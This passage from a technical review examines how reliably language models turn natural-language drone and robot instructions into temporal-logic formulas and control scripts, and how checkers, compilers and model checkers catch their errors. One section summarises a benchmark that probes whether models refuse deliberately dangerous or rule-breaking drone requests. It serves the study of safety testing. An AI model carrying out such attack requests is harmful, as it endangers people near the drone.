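| Tower, then home | accepts | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| Tower, then home through the yard | rejects | accepts | rejects | rejects |
| Tower, never home | rejects | rejects | accepts | rejects |
| Never takes off | rejects | rejects | rejects | accepts |

All four formulas accept the good flight, so testing them on it does not show which are faulty. Each faulty formula also accepts a bad flight, so even a valid proof that a script satisfies it would be of little use.

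### How often language models translate correctly

Traditionally, an expert in formal methods writes the formula. Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) write in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* that such experts are scarce and expensive, and that many organisations therefore skip formal analysis or keep it for a few requirements. An operator can afford an expert for a rule that applies to every flight, but can hardly afford one for each farmer's request. The expert also has to interpret the user's sentence and may need to ask what it means.

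A language model can write the formulas at much lower cost. Newcomb and Ochoa asked six models to turn 15 requirements from real software documents into formulas, five times each, and checked all 450 results by hand. GPT 5.2 was right in 83 per cent of its attempts and GPT 5-mini in 63 per cent, and the other four models fell in between. The most common mistake was omitted logic, with 32 cases. In another 23 cases the formula could be true even though the system broke the requirement, and in 18 a temporal operator was missing.

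One requirement allowed a manual override except under two special conditions. A typical wrong formula required the override to be available when neither condition held, but did not forbid it when either did. The same mistake with a drone would turn "photographs are allowed except over the yard" into "outside the yard, photographs are allowed", which does not forbid photographs over the yard.

*End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (Bayat, Ozay and colleagues, 2026) reports lower scores on a larger test of 5,900 randomly generated formulas, each paired with an English sentence. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, with 69 per cent correct when its prompt contained examples, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash came last with 47 per cent. Accuracy fell as the formulas grew more complex, while sentence length mattered much less. This drop matters somewhat less for drone operators,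 whose instructions rarely need the deeply nested formulas in this test.

However, Opus 4.7 correctly translated only 48 per cent of the instructions for a robot moving among coloured regions. These instructions came from the same random formulas, and nobody would give some of them to a robot, so it would probably do better on ordinary requests. The later steps were far more reliable. When the translation was correct and the planning software supported it, the software found a controller 97 per cent of the time, and all of those controllers satisfied their formulas.

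A literal translation can also differ from ordinary usage. One example in the benchmark's prompt pairs "If prop_1 holds, then from that point on prop_2 must always hold" with the formula *prop_1* → G *prop_2*, in which *prop_1* matters only at the first moment. Suppose an operator says, "If the battery runs low, stay out of the yard from then on." Under the same translation, any drone that takes off with a full battery satisfies the rule, even if it enters the yard after its battery runs low. The operator almost certainly means G(*low* → G ¬*y*), which applies the battery condition throughout the flight.

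In some systems, grounding, which means matching names to the right things, causes more errors than the logic. *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (2025) criticizes the near-perfect scores on older benchmarks for ignoring grounding. *GinSign* (2025) tested Lang2LTL, an earlier translator, with and without it. Lang2LTL got the logical structure right every time, but when grounding was also scored, its result fell to 74 per cent for traffic lights, 59 per cent for search and rescue and 39 per cent for a warehouse.

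An operator can remove part of this problem by defining a fixed vocabulary in advance, as Newcomb and Ochoa suggest. *ConformalNL2LTL* (2025) gives each object its own identifier, such as "box 1" and "box 2". For a drone, the equivalent is a map of the site with named zones, which somebody draws and checks once.

Automatic checks on the formula itself catch far fewer errors. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) presents a purpose-built translator whose formulas were grammatical in 94 per cent of cases. About 86 per cent also passed tests for being neither impossible to satisfy nor always true, yet only 28 per cent had the right meaning. *LTLGuard* (2026) found a similar gap with a small language model, whose formulas were grammatical in 93 per cent of cases but had the right meaning in only about 40 per cent. Larger current models do better, but these checks can't detect a wrong meaning whichever model writes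 the formula. The trivially true formula in the tower example would pass them, because some flights violate it.

### A second model as reviewer

A second model can compare the translation with the instruction. *LLM-Enhanced Symbolic Control for Safety-Critical Applications* (Bayat, Abate and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study from the same group, tested this on a vehicle model that has to reach one or more targets without touching an obstacle.

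The *Code Agent*, GPT-4o with a few worked examples in its prompt, extracts the edges of the area, the starting point, the targets and the corners of each obstacle, and puts them into a few lines of code. It doesn't write a formula or the controller itself. *Symbolic control* software divides the area into a grid, calculates which cells the vehicle could enter from each cell under each command, and uses the result to build a controller. The controller reaches the targets and avoids the obstacles, provided that the extracted numbers are right.

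The *Checker Agent*, also GPT-4o, compares the code with the instruction and either approves the code or lists the mismatches. In a worked example that Bayat and colleagues put in its prompt, the mismatches are an area that ends at 8.0 instead of 5.0 and an obstacle that ends at 6.5 instead of 6.0. If the Checker Agent finds any mismatches, the Code Agent tries again. If the code is still wrong after two rounds, the system stops and sends the mismatches to the user.

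The test used 20 environments and three wordings of each task, 60 instructions in all:

| Method | Instructions correct (of 60) | Tasks solved in at least one wording (of 20) | Tasks solved in all three wordings (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model plans the path itself | 7 | 4 | 0 |
| Code Agent alone | 34 | 14 | 9 |
| Code Agent and Checker Agent | 39 | 16 | 10 |

The paper's abstract reports that success rose from 20 to 80 per cent, counting a task as solved if any of its three wordings worked. A user types only one wording, so the share of individual instructions that succeeded, which rose from 12 to 65 per cent, is a better guide. Most of that gain came from letting the symbolic control software work out the path.

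All the errors came from misreading the instruction, and the code always had the right form. With both agents in place, 21 instructions still didn't lead to correct code, and the Checker Agent blocked the wrong code "except for a few cases", in Bayat and colleagues' words. It therefore did more to stop wrong code than to correct it. In one case it caught obstacles that the Code Agent had put in the wrong place. In longer loops, the Code Agent sometimes produced wrong code that looked valid enough to pass, so the researchers set the limit at two rounds. Their categories don't include correct code that the Checker Agent rejected, so the study gives no rate of false alarms.

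Of the 16 tasks that the two agents solved, six failed in at least one wording. The wordings differed partly in how they described an obstacle, for example by its corners or by its centre and side lengths. Bayat and colleagues consider this performance fairly robust, but a user cannot know which description will work.

### A specification from a second model

Seeing the first model's answer may bias a reviewer. *As You Wish* (Zuzuárregui and Carpin, 2026) describes a planning system for farm robots that avoids this. One agent turns the instruction into a mission plan, while a second agent, which doesn't see the plan, turns the same instruction into temporal logic. Both run on Claude Sonnet 4. Before the comparison, the agents share only the number of tasks each has found, because the researchers noticed that even trivial extra information biased the results.

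A program called Spot then generates sample sequences of events that satisfy the formula. An arbiter, either a person or another model, decides whether these sequences fit the instruction. In the experiments, the arbiter was GPT-5, which comes from a different company. If the arbiter rejects the sequences, the second agent rewrites the formula. If the arbiter accepts them, the model checker SPIN searches for any way the plan could violate the formula. If SPIN finds one, the plan goes back to the first agent.

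Zuzuárregui and Carpin ran 14 missions five times each, and 63 of the 70 runs succeeded. The system recorded 16 conflicts and resolved 10 without help, so the second derivation caught real discrepancies. Vague wording seems to have made the task harder. A mission with nested conditions succeeded in all five runs when the instruction gave exact values and in two of five when it used words such as "low", though five runs each are too few to measure the effect.

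Three runs of that vaguely worded mission failed, but the results list only two conflicts for it. So in at least one failure, either the agents never agreed on the number of tasks, or every check passed and the mission still wasn't what the user wanted. The paper does not specify which.

The arbiter also handled an ambiguous request to "take 2 CO2 readings of two trees next to each other". This could mean two readings at each tree, one at each tree, or two at a point between them. GPT-5 rejected the first formula, and the second agent changed its interpretation. But GPT-5 had only the user's sentence and the background files, so it could pick the most likely meaning but couldn't confirm that it was the right one.

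### When two models make the same mistake

A second derivation catches a misreading only if the two models don't misread the sentence in the same way. Suppose each model misreads 10 sentences in 100. If their errors are independent, both misread the same sentence about once in 100. But if 8 of the 10 errors come from wording that misleads both models in the same way, the plan and the specification are wrong together 8 times in 100, and the check passes because they agree.

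Engineers have already seen this problem in *N-version programming*, where separate teams write the same program and a computer compares the outputs. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) explains that the teams all work from one specification, and that people with similar training tend to misread its ambiguous parts in the same way.

Language models do this too. In *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts*, Councilman, Fu and colleagues (2025) asked six models, ten times each, for a program that copies a file from one path to another on a remote computer. The request didn't say which computer held the original. All six models assumed the original was on the controlling computer, possibly because the usual copy command does so by default, and none of the 60 programs was correct. Adding a model from another company would not have exposed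 the mistake.

Newcomb and Ochoa's results support this. Four of the six models failed on the manual override requirement in all five attempts, and three failed every time on a requirement that only the person who started a call could talk. These 2 requirements out of 15 accounted for about two fifths of all the wrong formulas, even though the models came from four companies.

A second derivation therefore helps catch slips that vary from one attempt to the next, such as a dropped phrase or a wrong number. If the two versions disagree, that is a good reason to stop and look, but agreement is only weak evidence that both are right. *Structural-Ambiguity-Aware Translation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) returns a set of candidate formulas for an ambiguous instruction rather than a single answer. Someone still has to choose among them, and only the user knows which one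 is right.

### Asking the user to confirm

Asking the user for more detail does not always help. *Distill* (2026) discusses a nurse whose phrase "follow up with" left a robot's task unclear, and notes that people who write out a task step by step tend to specify too much. Questions also have to be easy to answer. Terashima, Yano and Tamukoh (2026) design theirs to be easy in *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions*, because hard questions can draw wrong or uncertain replies.

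Councilman and colleagues propose showing the user a formal statement that reads almost like English. Their system, Astrogator, works with Ansible, a language for setting up and managing computers. A typical *formal query* begins with "move file from remote", followed by the two paths. A user who doesn't know Ansible can tell from the word "remote" which computer is meant. Where the program needs the exact name of a software package, a query can use a plain name such as "numpy", and a knowledge base supplies the exact name for each operating system.

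Once the user has approved the query, a verifier works out the effects of the generated program and compares them with the query. The query leaves some details open, so it should allow every program that the user would accept and some that the user wouldn't. Those unwanted programs pass the verifier, so Astrogator also lists the assumptions that a program makes, such as that a certain file already exists, for the user to accept or reject.

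The researchers tested the verifier on 1,260 programs for 21 tasks. It accepted 277 of the 334 correct programs (83 per cent) and rejected 856 of the 926 incorrect ones (92 per cent). Because most of the programs were incorrect, the 70 false acceptances made up a fifth of all acceptances. Of those 70, 49 came from the file-copying task. These programs copied from the wrong computer, but the result would be right if that computer held a file with the same contents. The verifier listed this assumption in its output, so a user who read it could have rejected the programs. However, the researchers counted any program that satisfied the query as accepted.

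Councilman and colleagues wrote the queries by hand and did not test whether users notice a wrong one, so these figures measure only the verifier's performance. Ansible is also an easier domain than flight, because it is mostly the computer's final state that matters, while a drone can do damage on the way. The researchers expect their approach to work best for small, specialised languages. A drone's command library resembles such a language, but scripts in unrestricted Python do not.

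The 2026 system from Bayat and colleagues includes a confirmation step for temporal logic. Fixed rules turn the formula back into English, and the user approves the result before the software builds a controller. Fixed rules are safer than a language model, which might describe what the formula ought to mean rather than what it does mean. Bayat and colleagues have not yet evaluated this step, and the English could be ambiguous. F(*t* ∧ F *h*) and F *t* ∧ F *h* would both come out roughly as "eventually the drone inspects the tower and eventually it is at home", unless the rules show where the brackets go. The drone starts at home, so only the first formula requires it to return after the inspection.

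Example flights may be easier to judge than either version. Zuzuárregui and Carpin's system can show its sample sequences to a person instead of GPT-5. Most people would reject a flight that inspects the tower and never returns, even if they would overlook a pair of brackets. This check works only if the sample includes such a flight.

### What standing rules add

Even a careful user would miss some errors. One farmer, estimating the length, asked Zuzuárregui and Carpin's system for a 300-foot row in a field that measured about 285 by 275 feet. The model had the true dimensions but didn't flag the mismatch. The results list a mission to plant 300 feet of long beans, apparently the same one, as successful in all five runs. The plan matched the request, but the robot would have had to leave the field to carry it out. Asking the farmer to confirm the length would not have caught the error, because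 he meant 300 feet.

A standing rule that the robot must stay inside the field would have exposed the problem. No plan can satisfy both the rule and the request, so the system could report the contradiction and ask the farmer what to do. Zuzuárregui and Carpin call for constraints that apply to every mission. Their system uses a restricted form of temporal logic without the operator G, but U can still impose a ban for the length of a mission. In the tower example, (¬*y*) U (*t* ∧ (¬*y* U *h*)) keeps the drone out of the yard until it has inspected the tower and returned home.

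Standing rules also protect against a bad translation. If the model leaves out the words about the yard, a permanent ban on the yard still applies. But the rules cannot show that the drone inspected the right tower, or any tower, so the user still has to confirm the task.

The rules also need correct grounding, as the misplaced flight area at the Orlando drone show demonstrated. A fixed rule can be too restrictive, for example if the next job is to inspect something inside the yard. Some guards, such as RoboGuard, adapt their rules to the robot's surroundings, but a language model then has to work out what the rules mean in each new place, and it can get that wrong too.

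## Restricting and checking the program text

Some faults in a script, such as a call to a command that doesn't exist, are wrong whatever the user meant, so a program can detect them and reject the script without a specification. These checks only read the text, so they take a fraction of a second and leave fewer scripts for the slower methods. A script that passes them has *static validity*. Some papers call this "semantic" correctness, although it has little to do with what the user wanted.

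### Six checks on a faulty script

Suppose the farmer asks, "Photograph the gate from ten metres up, then come home", and a weak model writes this:

```python
import requests                        # 1
drone.fly_to(gate, speed=2)            # 2
drone.takeoff(altitude=-10)            # 3
drone.take_picture()                   # 4
if drone.battery() < reserve:          # 5
    drone.fly_to(home, speed="slow")   # 6
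drone.land(                            # 7
```

Every line contains a fault. Line 7 would prevent Python from running the script at all. If someone fixed only that line, Python would run the script and detect a fault such as the unknown command in line 4 only when it reached that line, possibly with the drone already in the air.

**Parsing** splits the text into words and symbols and matches them against the language's grammar. It fails at line 7, which has an unclosed bracket. Once the text is grammatical, the parser produces a *syntax tree*, a structured version of the script that the other checks use.

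**Command names** can be checked just by looking them up in the drone's library. It has `take_photo` but no `take_picture`, so line 4 fails. In an early test of AeroGen by Astu and Simmhan, two models small enough to run on a local computer also invented functions.

**Argument types and ranges** come from the library's documentation. Line 6 gives a word where the speed must be a number, and line 3 gives a negative altitude. This check examines each value separately, so it can confirm that a destination is outside the forbidden yard, but not that the straight line to it stays outside.

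**Order of commands** matters because some commands depend on earlier ones. The checker tracks whether the drone is on the ground or in the air, and detects that line 2 tells the drone to fly before the take-off command on line 3. It must follow every branch of the script, because a take-off inside an `if` may never happen.

**Data defined before use** is a similar check for values. Line 5 compares the battery with `reserve`, which no earlier line defines.

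The last check covers **imports and outside contacts**. Line 1 loads `requests`, a Python library for exchanging data with web servers, which a flight to the gate does not need. Under an *allow-list*, a script may use only the few libraries on the list. This is safer than banning specific libraries, because nobody can anticipate every harmful one.

Reading the text is not enough to enforce an allow-list in Python, because a script can assemble the name of a library while it runs. The operator also needs a *sandbox*, a closed environment in which the operating system denies the script access to files and the network and lets it reach the drone only through the command library. A time limit stops scripts that never finish. The sandbox protects the computer and its data, but it does not block a permitted `fly_to` command that sends the drone into the barn.

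After repairs, the script might look like this:

```python
drone.takeoff(altitude=10)             # 1
drone.fly_to(gate, speed=2)            # 2
drone.take_photo()                     # 3
reserve = 30                           # 4
if drone.battery() < reserve:          # 5
    drone.fly_to(home, speed=2)        # 6
drone.land()                           # 7
```

The script passes all six checks but is still wrong, because the drone flies home only if its battery is low and otherwise lands beside the gate. AeroEval's simulated flights showed that faults like this are common.

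### Free Python, a small language or a typed plan

What these checks can find depends on what code the model may write. Python gives the model the most freedom, letting it calculate positions, repeat steps and define new functions, as in Code as Policies, but this also makes scripts harder to check. In `drone.fly_to(p, speed=v/2)`, the speed may be impossible to determine before the script runs, so a range check must either let the command through or risk rejecting a harmless one. A script can also give a command another name. After `go = drone.fly_to`, the call `go(barn)` moves the drone without mentioning `fly_to`. No checker can determine for every Python program whether its loops will end.

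A small robot language leaves out most of this. If its grammar has no import statement and no way to rename a command, the problems they cause disappear. It can still have conditions and loops, so the checker must handle branches and values that are unknown until the script runs. However, a script can do only what the language's designers foresaw. Models have also been trained on a great deal of Python and none of the new language, so the prompt has to include an explanation of it.

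A *typed plan* lists commands in order, each with fixed fields for values such as a destination and a speed. If the fields accept only plain numbers and names, a checker can read every value before take-off. The list has only one path, so checking the order takes one pass. The farmer's original eight-line script has four paths, because the drone can leave the loop before any of the three places or complete it. Ten independent `if` statements in a row would allow up to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 paths.

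A plain list cannot express a condition such as "turn back early if the battery runs low". The designers can add a field for the minimum charge and write the code that applies it themselves. This is usually better than having a model rewrite the condition for every flight, because people write and test it only once. Typed plans are therefore probably the better choice for an operator whose drones repeat a few kinds of job. Python makes more sense for jobs that nobody can predict, but it needs much more checking afterwards.

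### VeBot's robot language and compiler

*An Environment-Aware Verification Framework for LLM-Generated Robot Control Programs* (Nie, Wang et al., 2026) describes VeBot, a system that uses a small language to control a wheeled household robot with an arm. Typical commands are `forward 3;`, `grasp "bottle";` and `goto 0,0,90;`, where the three numbers are two coordinates and a heading in degrees. Other commands list the objects in view or ask the user a question. Conditions, loops and arithmetic work as in Python.

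A compiler checks each script in three passes. The *lexical* pass splits the text into names, numbers and symbols, and it rejects `1var` because a name cannot begin with a digit. The *syntactic* pass checks these pieces against the grammar and rejects `forward 10, 5;` because `forward` takes one number. The third pass, which Nie and colleagues call *semantic*, looks for undefined variables, wrong types, values out of range and missing prerequisites. For example, `goto` requires an earlier `slam`, the command that starts the robot's mapping and positioning software.

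When the compiler finds an error, it skips the faulty fragment and continues checking, so the model receives several error reports at once. Each report gives the line number, the faulty code and the cause. The model then rewrites the script, and the checks start again.

Nie and colleagues describe the prerequisite check as a walk through the syntax tree in program order but don't explain how it handles branches. If `slam` were inside an `if` block and `goto` came after the block, a check that followed only the order of the text would pass the script, even though `slam` might never run.

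The compiler turns a valid script into a *control-flow graph*. Each node is a series of commands without a branch, and the arrows show which node can come next. An `if` has two outgoing arrows, one for each result of its condition.

### Checking one segment at a time

The compiler cannot tell whether the robot can reach a given point, because its map is incomplete at the start and people move furniture. VeBot therefore alternates between checking and acting:

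1. It takes the next command in the graph and checks it against the current map and the robot's state. A movement must not cause a collision. An object to be grasped must be within reach, in a position that the arm can manage.
2. If the command passes, VeBot adds it to the verified segment and updates the predicted state. After `forward 2`, for instance, it assumes that the robot is two metres further on.
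3. If the command leads into an unmapped area, VeBot can neither accept nor reject it. It adds a move to the nearest reachable point on the known map and ends the segment there.
4. If the command would cause a collision, the segment ends and the model receives an error message.
5. If the next branch depends on something that the robot has not yet observed, the segment also ends.
6. The robot runs the verified segment. VeBot then updates the map and resumes checking where it stopped.

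Nie and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that has to fetch a television remote control. The script starts the mapping software and sends the robot to point (1, 4), which is not yet on the map. VeBot approves starting the mapping and moving to the nearest known point. From there the map covers more of the room, so VeBot can check the rest of the route. The next branch depends on whether the remote is among the detected objects, so VeBot has to pause its checking again until the robot has looked. Once the robot has seen the remote, VeBot approves the grasp. VeBot then finds that the delivery point (3, 2) is unreachable and prompts the model for a correction.

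By then the robot is already holding the remote, so the model can no longer replace the whole script and must write a new ending that starts from the robot's current state. A compiler error only causes a delay, because the robot hasn't moved yet.

The verification of a segment can also go out of date. If someone pushes a chair into the robot's way after the check, the approval is based on an old map. Nie and colleagues leave such unexpected changes to future work, so the robot still needs a safeguard that acts while it moves.

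### What VeBot's success rates measure

The researchers tested VeBot on 35 simulated tasks, seven in each of five groups: handling objects, exploration, fetching things, talking with people, and vague requests such as "I am thirsty". They compared it with three methods that write Python. Code as Policies had one attempt. An extended version of it could use Python's error messages to repair its code, as could ProgPrompt, which also writes its own assertions. VeBot and the two methods that could repair their code had up to five rounds of repair.

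VeBot succeeded in over 88 per cent of the simulated tasks with each of five language models, from the small Qwen-8B to GPT-4o. None of the other methods reached 60 per cent with any model. On a real robot in a single room, with 15 tasks, the results were similar:

| Model | Code as Policies | With error messages | ProgPrompt | VeBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-8B | 3 of 15 | 5 | 5 | 12 |
| Qwen-14B | 4 | 7 | 7 | 13 |
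| GPT-OSS-20B | 5 | 6 | 7 | 13 |
| Qwen-32B | 5 | 6 | 8 | 13 |
| GPT-4o | 6 | 7 | 8 | 14 |

VeBot's success rates on the real robot were 80 to 93 per cent. The smallest model with VeBot did better than GPT-4o with any of the other methods, which is useful for a robot that has to run its model on board. VeBot also needed fewer rounds of repair, averaging 1.2 to 1.9 compared with 2.7 to 4.0 for the other methods. In the simulated tests a failed task counted as five rounds, and if the same rule applied here, these averages partly reflect the success rates.

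However, a task counted as successful if the code ran without program errors or failures during execution, whether or not the robot did what the user asked. The one-line script `say "Hello";` would count as a successful reply to "I am thirsty". The researchers may well have noticed if the robot had done nothing useful, but the published criterion doesn't test for it. The figures are therefore good evidence of static validity and of fewer collisions and planning failures, but weak evidence of semantic correctness.

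Nie and colleagues also did not separately test VeBot's simpler language, clearer error messages and check against the map. The results therefore do not show how much someone who wants to keep Python would gain from clearer error messages alone.

### PEACE and the typed plan

*PEACE* (Uysal, Kehrer and Panichella, 2026) uses a typed plan for drones. One call to a language model produces a short explanation and an ordered list of commands from a fixed set. For "Take off to 5 meters then move forward 3 meters", the list is `takeoff(5)` and `forward(3)`. A separate program carries out the commands in order and calls the model again only if a command fails, and only a limited number of times.

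A plan that breaks the format never reaches the drone. Another layer checks every movement command against a minimum and maximum altitude and a geofence around the take-off point. Both checks use only simple geometry, so engineers can verify this layer without knowing anything about the language model.

If a command would cross the geofence, the layer cancels it and reports the failure so that the model can plan again. If an altitude is out of range, the layer instead changes it to the nearest permitted value. For example, if the ceiling is 30 metres and the user wants a photograph from 50, the drone will take it from 30, which is safe but may be useless. Cancelling and reporting seems better in both cases, at least when the altitude is part of the task.

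Uysal and colleagues also had problems with the order of commands for starting the motors and handing control to the external program. They conclude that each command should set up its own preconditions rather than rely on the model to do it. If `fly_to` took off by itself whenever the drone was on the ground, the faulty order in line 2 of the farmer's script would do no harm.

The system has flown only in simulation. The researchers wrote 108 instructions, including eight requests for a safety violation, and describe how the system behaved. PEACE shows that the design is workable, but it gives no success rates. Plans were most reliable when the instruction contained exact numbers that fit directly into the fields. Missions with several dependent steps were more fragile, because an undetected failure in one step can ruin the next. The plan also cannot react to an object that moves after planning,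 unless the movement makes a command fail.

### Rules that exist only in the prompt

AeroGen, by contrast, lets the model write unrestricted Python. Its *guardrails*, as Astu and Simmhan call them, are passages in the model's prompt. Including all of them raised success on the harder missions from 8 to 100 per cent, but nothing forces the model to follow them, and Astu and Simmhan say that AeroGen is not a formal safety controller.

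The same group's later tests for AeroEval put the 100 per cent in perspective. These are the results for AeroGen's first attempt, without any repair:

| Model | Astu and Simmhan | Astu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 25 of 25 | not tested |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 of 25 | 21 of 50 |
| o3-mini | 16 of 25 | 17 of 50 |

The drop to 34 per cent is partly explained by the use of a weaker model, o3-mini, which scored only 64 per cent in the first paper. That cannot explain the rest, because Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 92 to 42 per cent, a drop far too large to be chance.

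The obstacle setting that Astu and colleagues varied can explain only some of the failures. With o3-mini, AeroGen completed nine of ten cable inspections, where the drone mostly follows a cable, but only two of ten deliveries, where it has to find a way around buildings. It also completed only one of ten farm surveys, where it typically started at the wrong edge of the field, a fault unrelated to obstacles.

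The test for success probably changed too. The first paper compares each flight with a reference prepared for the task, while AeroEval uses its own validators. Astu and colleagues do not reconcile the two sets of figures, so the size of each effect is unknown.

An earlier version of the AeroGen paper reported that o3-mini completed every mission at the first attempt. The model's rate fell from 100 to 64 to 34 per cent as the group repeated the missions more often and varied the conditions.

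Prompts often contain rules that a simple program could enforce. Tang, Chen and Ho (2024), in *Defining and Evaluating Physical Safety for Large Language Models*, tested drone control with a prompt that lists the permitted functions, allows simple mathematics libraries and forbids flights above 120 metres. The model can break these rules by mistake if they appear only in the prompt. An allow-list for functions and libraries and a range check on altitude would apply them to every script.

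The prompt also shows why choosing the ranges needs care. It gives 50 metres per second as the top of the speed setting and 44.7 as the legal maximum. A checker that took its limits from the command's description would accept a speed of 48, which is above the legal maximum.

### What a refusal contributes

Tang and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether a model would decline a dangerous request. Their benchmark has over 400 instructions in four groups: deliberate attacks, unintentionally dangerous requests, requests that break aviation rules, and ordinary tasks. Two automated judges based on GPT-3.5 assess each reply, and any code runs in a simulator.

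GPT-3.5 wrote the best code of the seven models in the main comparison but was also the most dangerous. It avoided collisions in only 14 per cent of the risky cases, compared with 99 per cent for CodeLlama-7B. Tang and colleagues see a trade-off between usefulness and safety, but judging from their numbers, part of it may have a more mundane explanation.

A second score counts only the risky cases in which the model refused, kept a safe distance or otherwise flew without a collision. CodeLlama-7B scored 55 per cent. In another 44 per cent of cases, its reply caused no collision but didn't count as safe behaviour either. Most of these replies were probably broken or irrelevant code, since the model also did badly at writing programs that run. GPT-3.5's two scores are almost equal, at 12.5 and 13.7 per cent, so its low safety score reflects dangerous code that worked.

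Models refused much more often when the prompt included examples of safe replies. GPT-3.5's score on the second measure rose from 12.5 to 87 per cent. Larger models also refused a larger share of deliberate attacks, from about 45 per cent for the smallest CodeLlama to over 85 per cent for the largest. These models are all from 2024 or earlier, so the percentages are weak evidence about 2026 models.

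Unlike the other checks on the text, a refusal is based on the purpose of the request. A script written to hurt somebody can be grammatical, use only permitted commands and stay within every range. The model can decline to write it if the user states that purpose openly, but has much less evidence to act on if the user conceals it.

Accidental danger is harder to recognise. The medium-sized and largest CodeLlama models both refused about 42 per cent of these requests, so increasing the model's size barely helped. One such request is to take off, fly above a car and land. The wording is harmless, but the drone could land on the car. A better model might detect this danger, but a program that compares the landing point with the positions of known objects would detect it every time, provided that the car is on the map.

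## Proving properties of a generated script

The farmer's repaired script passed every check on its text but would still land the drone beside the gate. To find that fault before take-off, a checker has to follow every path through the script and compare each result with a rule, such as "the drone lands only at home". Model checkers and SMT solvers can do this without running the script, but their proofs always apply to a model of the drone.

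### Searching a script for a violation

Suppose a drone has to photograph a gate and then land beside it, on a path that people use. The operator's rule is that if someone is below the drone, its next step must not be to land. Temporal logic has an operator X for "in the next step", so the rule is G(*person* → X ¬*land*). A language model writes this script:

```python
while drone.person_below():    # 1
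    drone.hover(seconds=5)     # 2
drone.take_photo()             # 3
drone.land()                   # 4
```

A converter parses the script and turns its syntax tree into an *automaton*, a finite set of states with arrows between them. The loop condition becomes a state with two exits, and each command becomes a state with one:

| State | What the drone does | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Check | looks for a person below | Hover if there is one, otherwise Photo |
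| Hover | waits five seconds | Check |
| Photo | photographs the gate | Land |
| Land | lands | Done |
| Done | nothing | Done |

The world also needs a model, which here has two states, "person" and "clear". At each step, the world can stay in its current state or switch to the other. The checker combines the two models into a *product automaton*, in which each state pairs a state of the script with a state of the world. That gives 5 × 2 = 10 states, with 20 arrows between them. The script breaks the rule if any arrow that the drone can reach leads from a state with a person below to a Land state.

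There is such an arrow, and the model checker returns a path to it as a *counterexample*:

| Step | Script | World |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Check | clear |
| 2 | Photo | person |
| 3 | Land | clear |

A passer-by arrives while the drone is taking the photograph, but the script has already checked for people and doesn't check again before landing. Moving line 3 to the top of the script fixes the fault, because the drone can then reach Land only from Check with nobody below. When the checker searches the new product automaton and finds no path that breaks the rule, this proves that no such path exists in this model.

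Someone could still walk under the drone while it descends. The stricter rule G ¬(*person* ∧ *land*) would forbid this, but no script that ever lands the drone could satisfy it, because in this model a person can appear at any step. The proof therefore covers only the decision to land, so a guard has to monitor the descent.

### Automatic conversion of robot programs

*Joint Verification and Refinement of Language Models for Safety-Constrained Planning* (Yang, Ward and colleagues, 2024) automates these steps for robot programs that a language model writes. Its converter can handle only the keywords and code structures for which it has built-in rules. Its model of the world contains every combination of the robot's yes-or-no observations, and any combination can follow any other.

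This design doesn't require anyone to describe the surroundings, and a proof covers every order in which the observations could arrive. But the checker may reject a script because of something that cannot happen, such as a wall that vanishes between two steps. The model also doubles in size with each new observation, so 20 observations give about a million states before the checker combines them with the script.

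In one demonstration, GPT-4o-mini wrote two programs that turn a wheeled robot right at an intersection. The rule was that the robot must not send a driving command in the step after it sees a pedestrian. One program stopped for a pedestrian and then drove on without checking again. The model checker found that this program breaks the rule when a second pedestrian arrives after the stop. The other program satisfied the rule.

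Another robot had to fetch a backpack and was allowed to ask for help only when both a person and the backpack were present. In the counterexample, a person takes the backpack away and answers "no", and the robot then asks the next person about a backpack that is no longer there. Yang and colleagues argue that tests would be unlikely to find this case, which seems right because a tester would have to think of it first.

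The researchers also used the verifier to produce training data. The model wrote programs for random driving tasks, the verifier kept those that satisfied three rules, and the researchers trained the model further on 100 of the resulting pairs of task and program. On new driving tasks, the probability of satisfying each rule rose by over 50 per cent, to nearly 100 per cent. With other robots and other rules, the average improvement was 30 per cent.

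On the driving tasks, however, adding one worked example to the prompt did as well as the training. The rules are also all prohibitions, so an empty program would satisfy them all and could end up in the training data. Yang and colleagues do not report how often the trained model's programs completed their tasks. The improvement is therefore in compliance with the rules, and part of it could come from programs that do less.

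### When verified programs run in sequence

Because the models grow so quickly, it would save a great deal of work to verify short programs once and then join them freely. Yang and colleagues present a theorem that is meant to allow this. It concerns safety properties in Alpern and Schneider's technical sense and has two conditions:

1. Each program satisfies the rule when it runs alone.
2. If the history so far has not broken the rule, adding the state in which one program hands over and the state in which the next one starts does not break it either.

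According to the theorem, the whole sequence then satisfies the rule too, in whatever order the programs run.

This works for the pedestrian rule because the rule concerns only two consecutive steps. Any two consecutive steps in the sequence are either within one of the programs or across the handover between them, and the conditions cover both cases.

An energy budget is different. Suppose a drone may use at most 80 per cent of a full battery between charges. This is a safety property, because once the drone has used more than 80 per cent, nothing it does later can undo the violation. Missions A and B each use 50 per cent, so each satisfies the rule alone. Between them the drone sits on the ground and uses nothing, so any history within the budget is still within it after the handover. Both conditions hold:

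- A alone: 50 ≤ 80
- B alone: 50 ≤ 80
- Handover: if *x* ≤ 80, then *x* + 0 ≤ 80

But the sequence uses 50 + 0 + 50 = 100 per cent, which breaks the rule, so the theorem is false as stated. The mistake is in the last step of its proof, where the whole sequence is said to contain no violation because neither the part before the handover nor the part after it contains one. This treats mission B as if it began with a full battery.

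Every rule in the paper concerns one step or two consecutive steps, so this gap does not affect the paper's demonstrations. It matters a great deal for mission-level safety, because battery reserves, total flying time and the number of visits to a restricted area all depend on what happened before the current program started.

One solution is to give each program a contract. A *precondition* is what must be true when the program starts, and a *postcondition* is what will be true when it ends. To keep 20 per cent of the battery in reserve, each mission has the precondition that the charge is at least 70 per cent and the postcondition that the mission has used no more than 50. If the drone starts mission A with 100 per cent, it may have only 50 left afterwards. That is less than the 70 that mission B requires, so a checker rejects the sequence before take-off. If the drone recharges between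 the missions, the same check passes.

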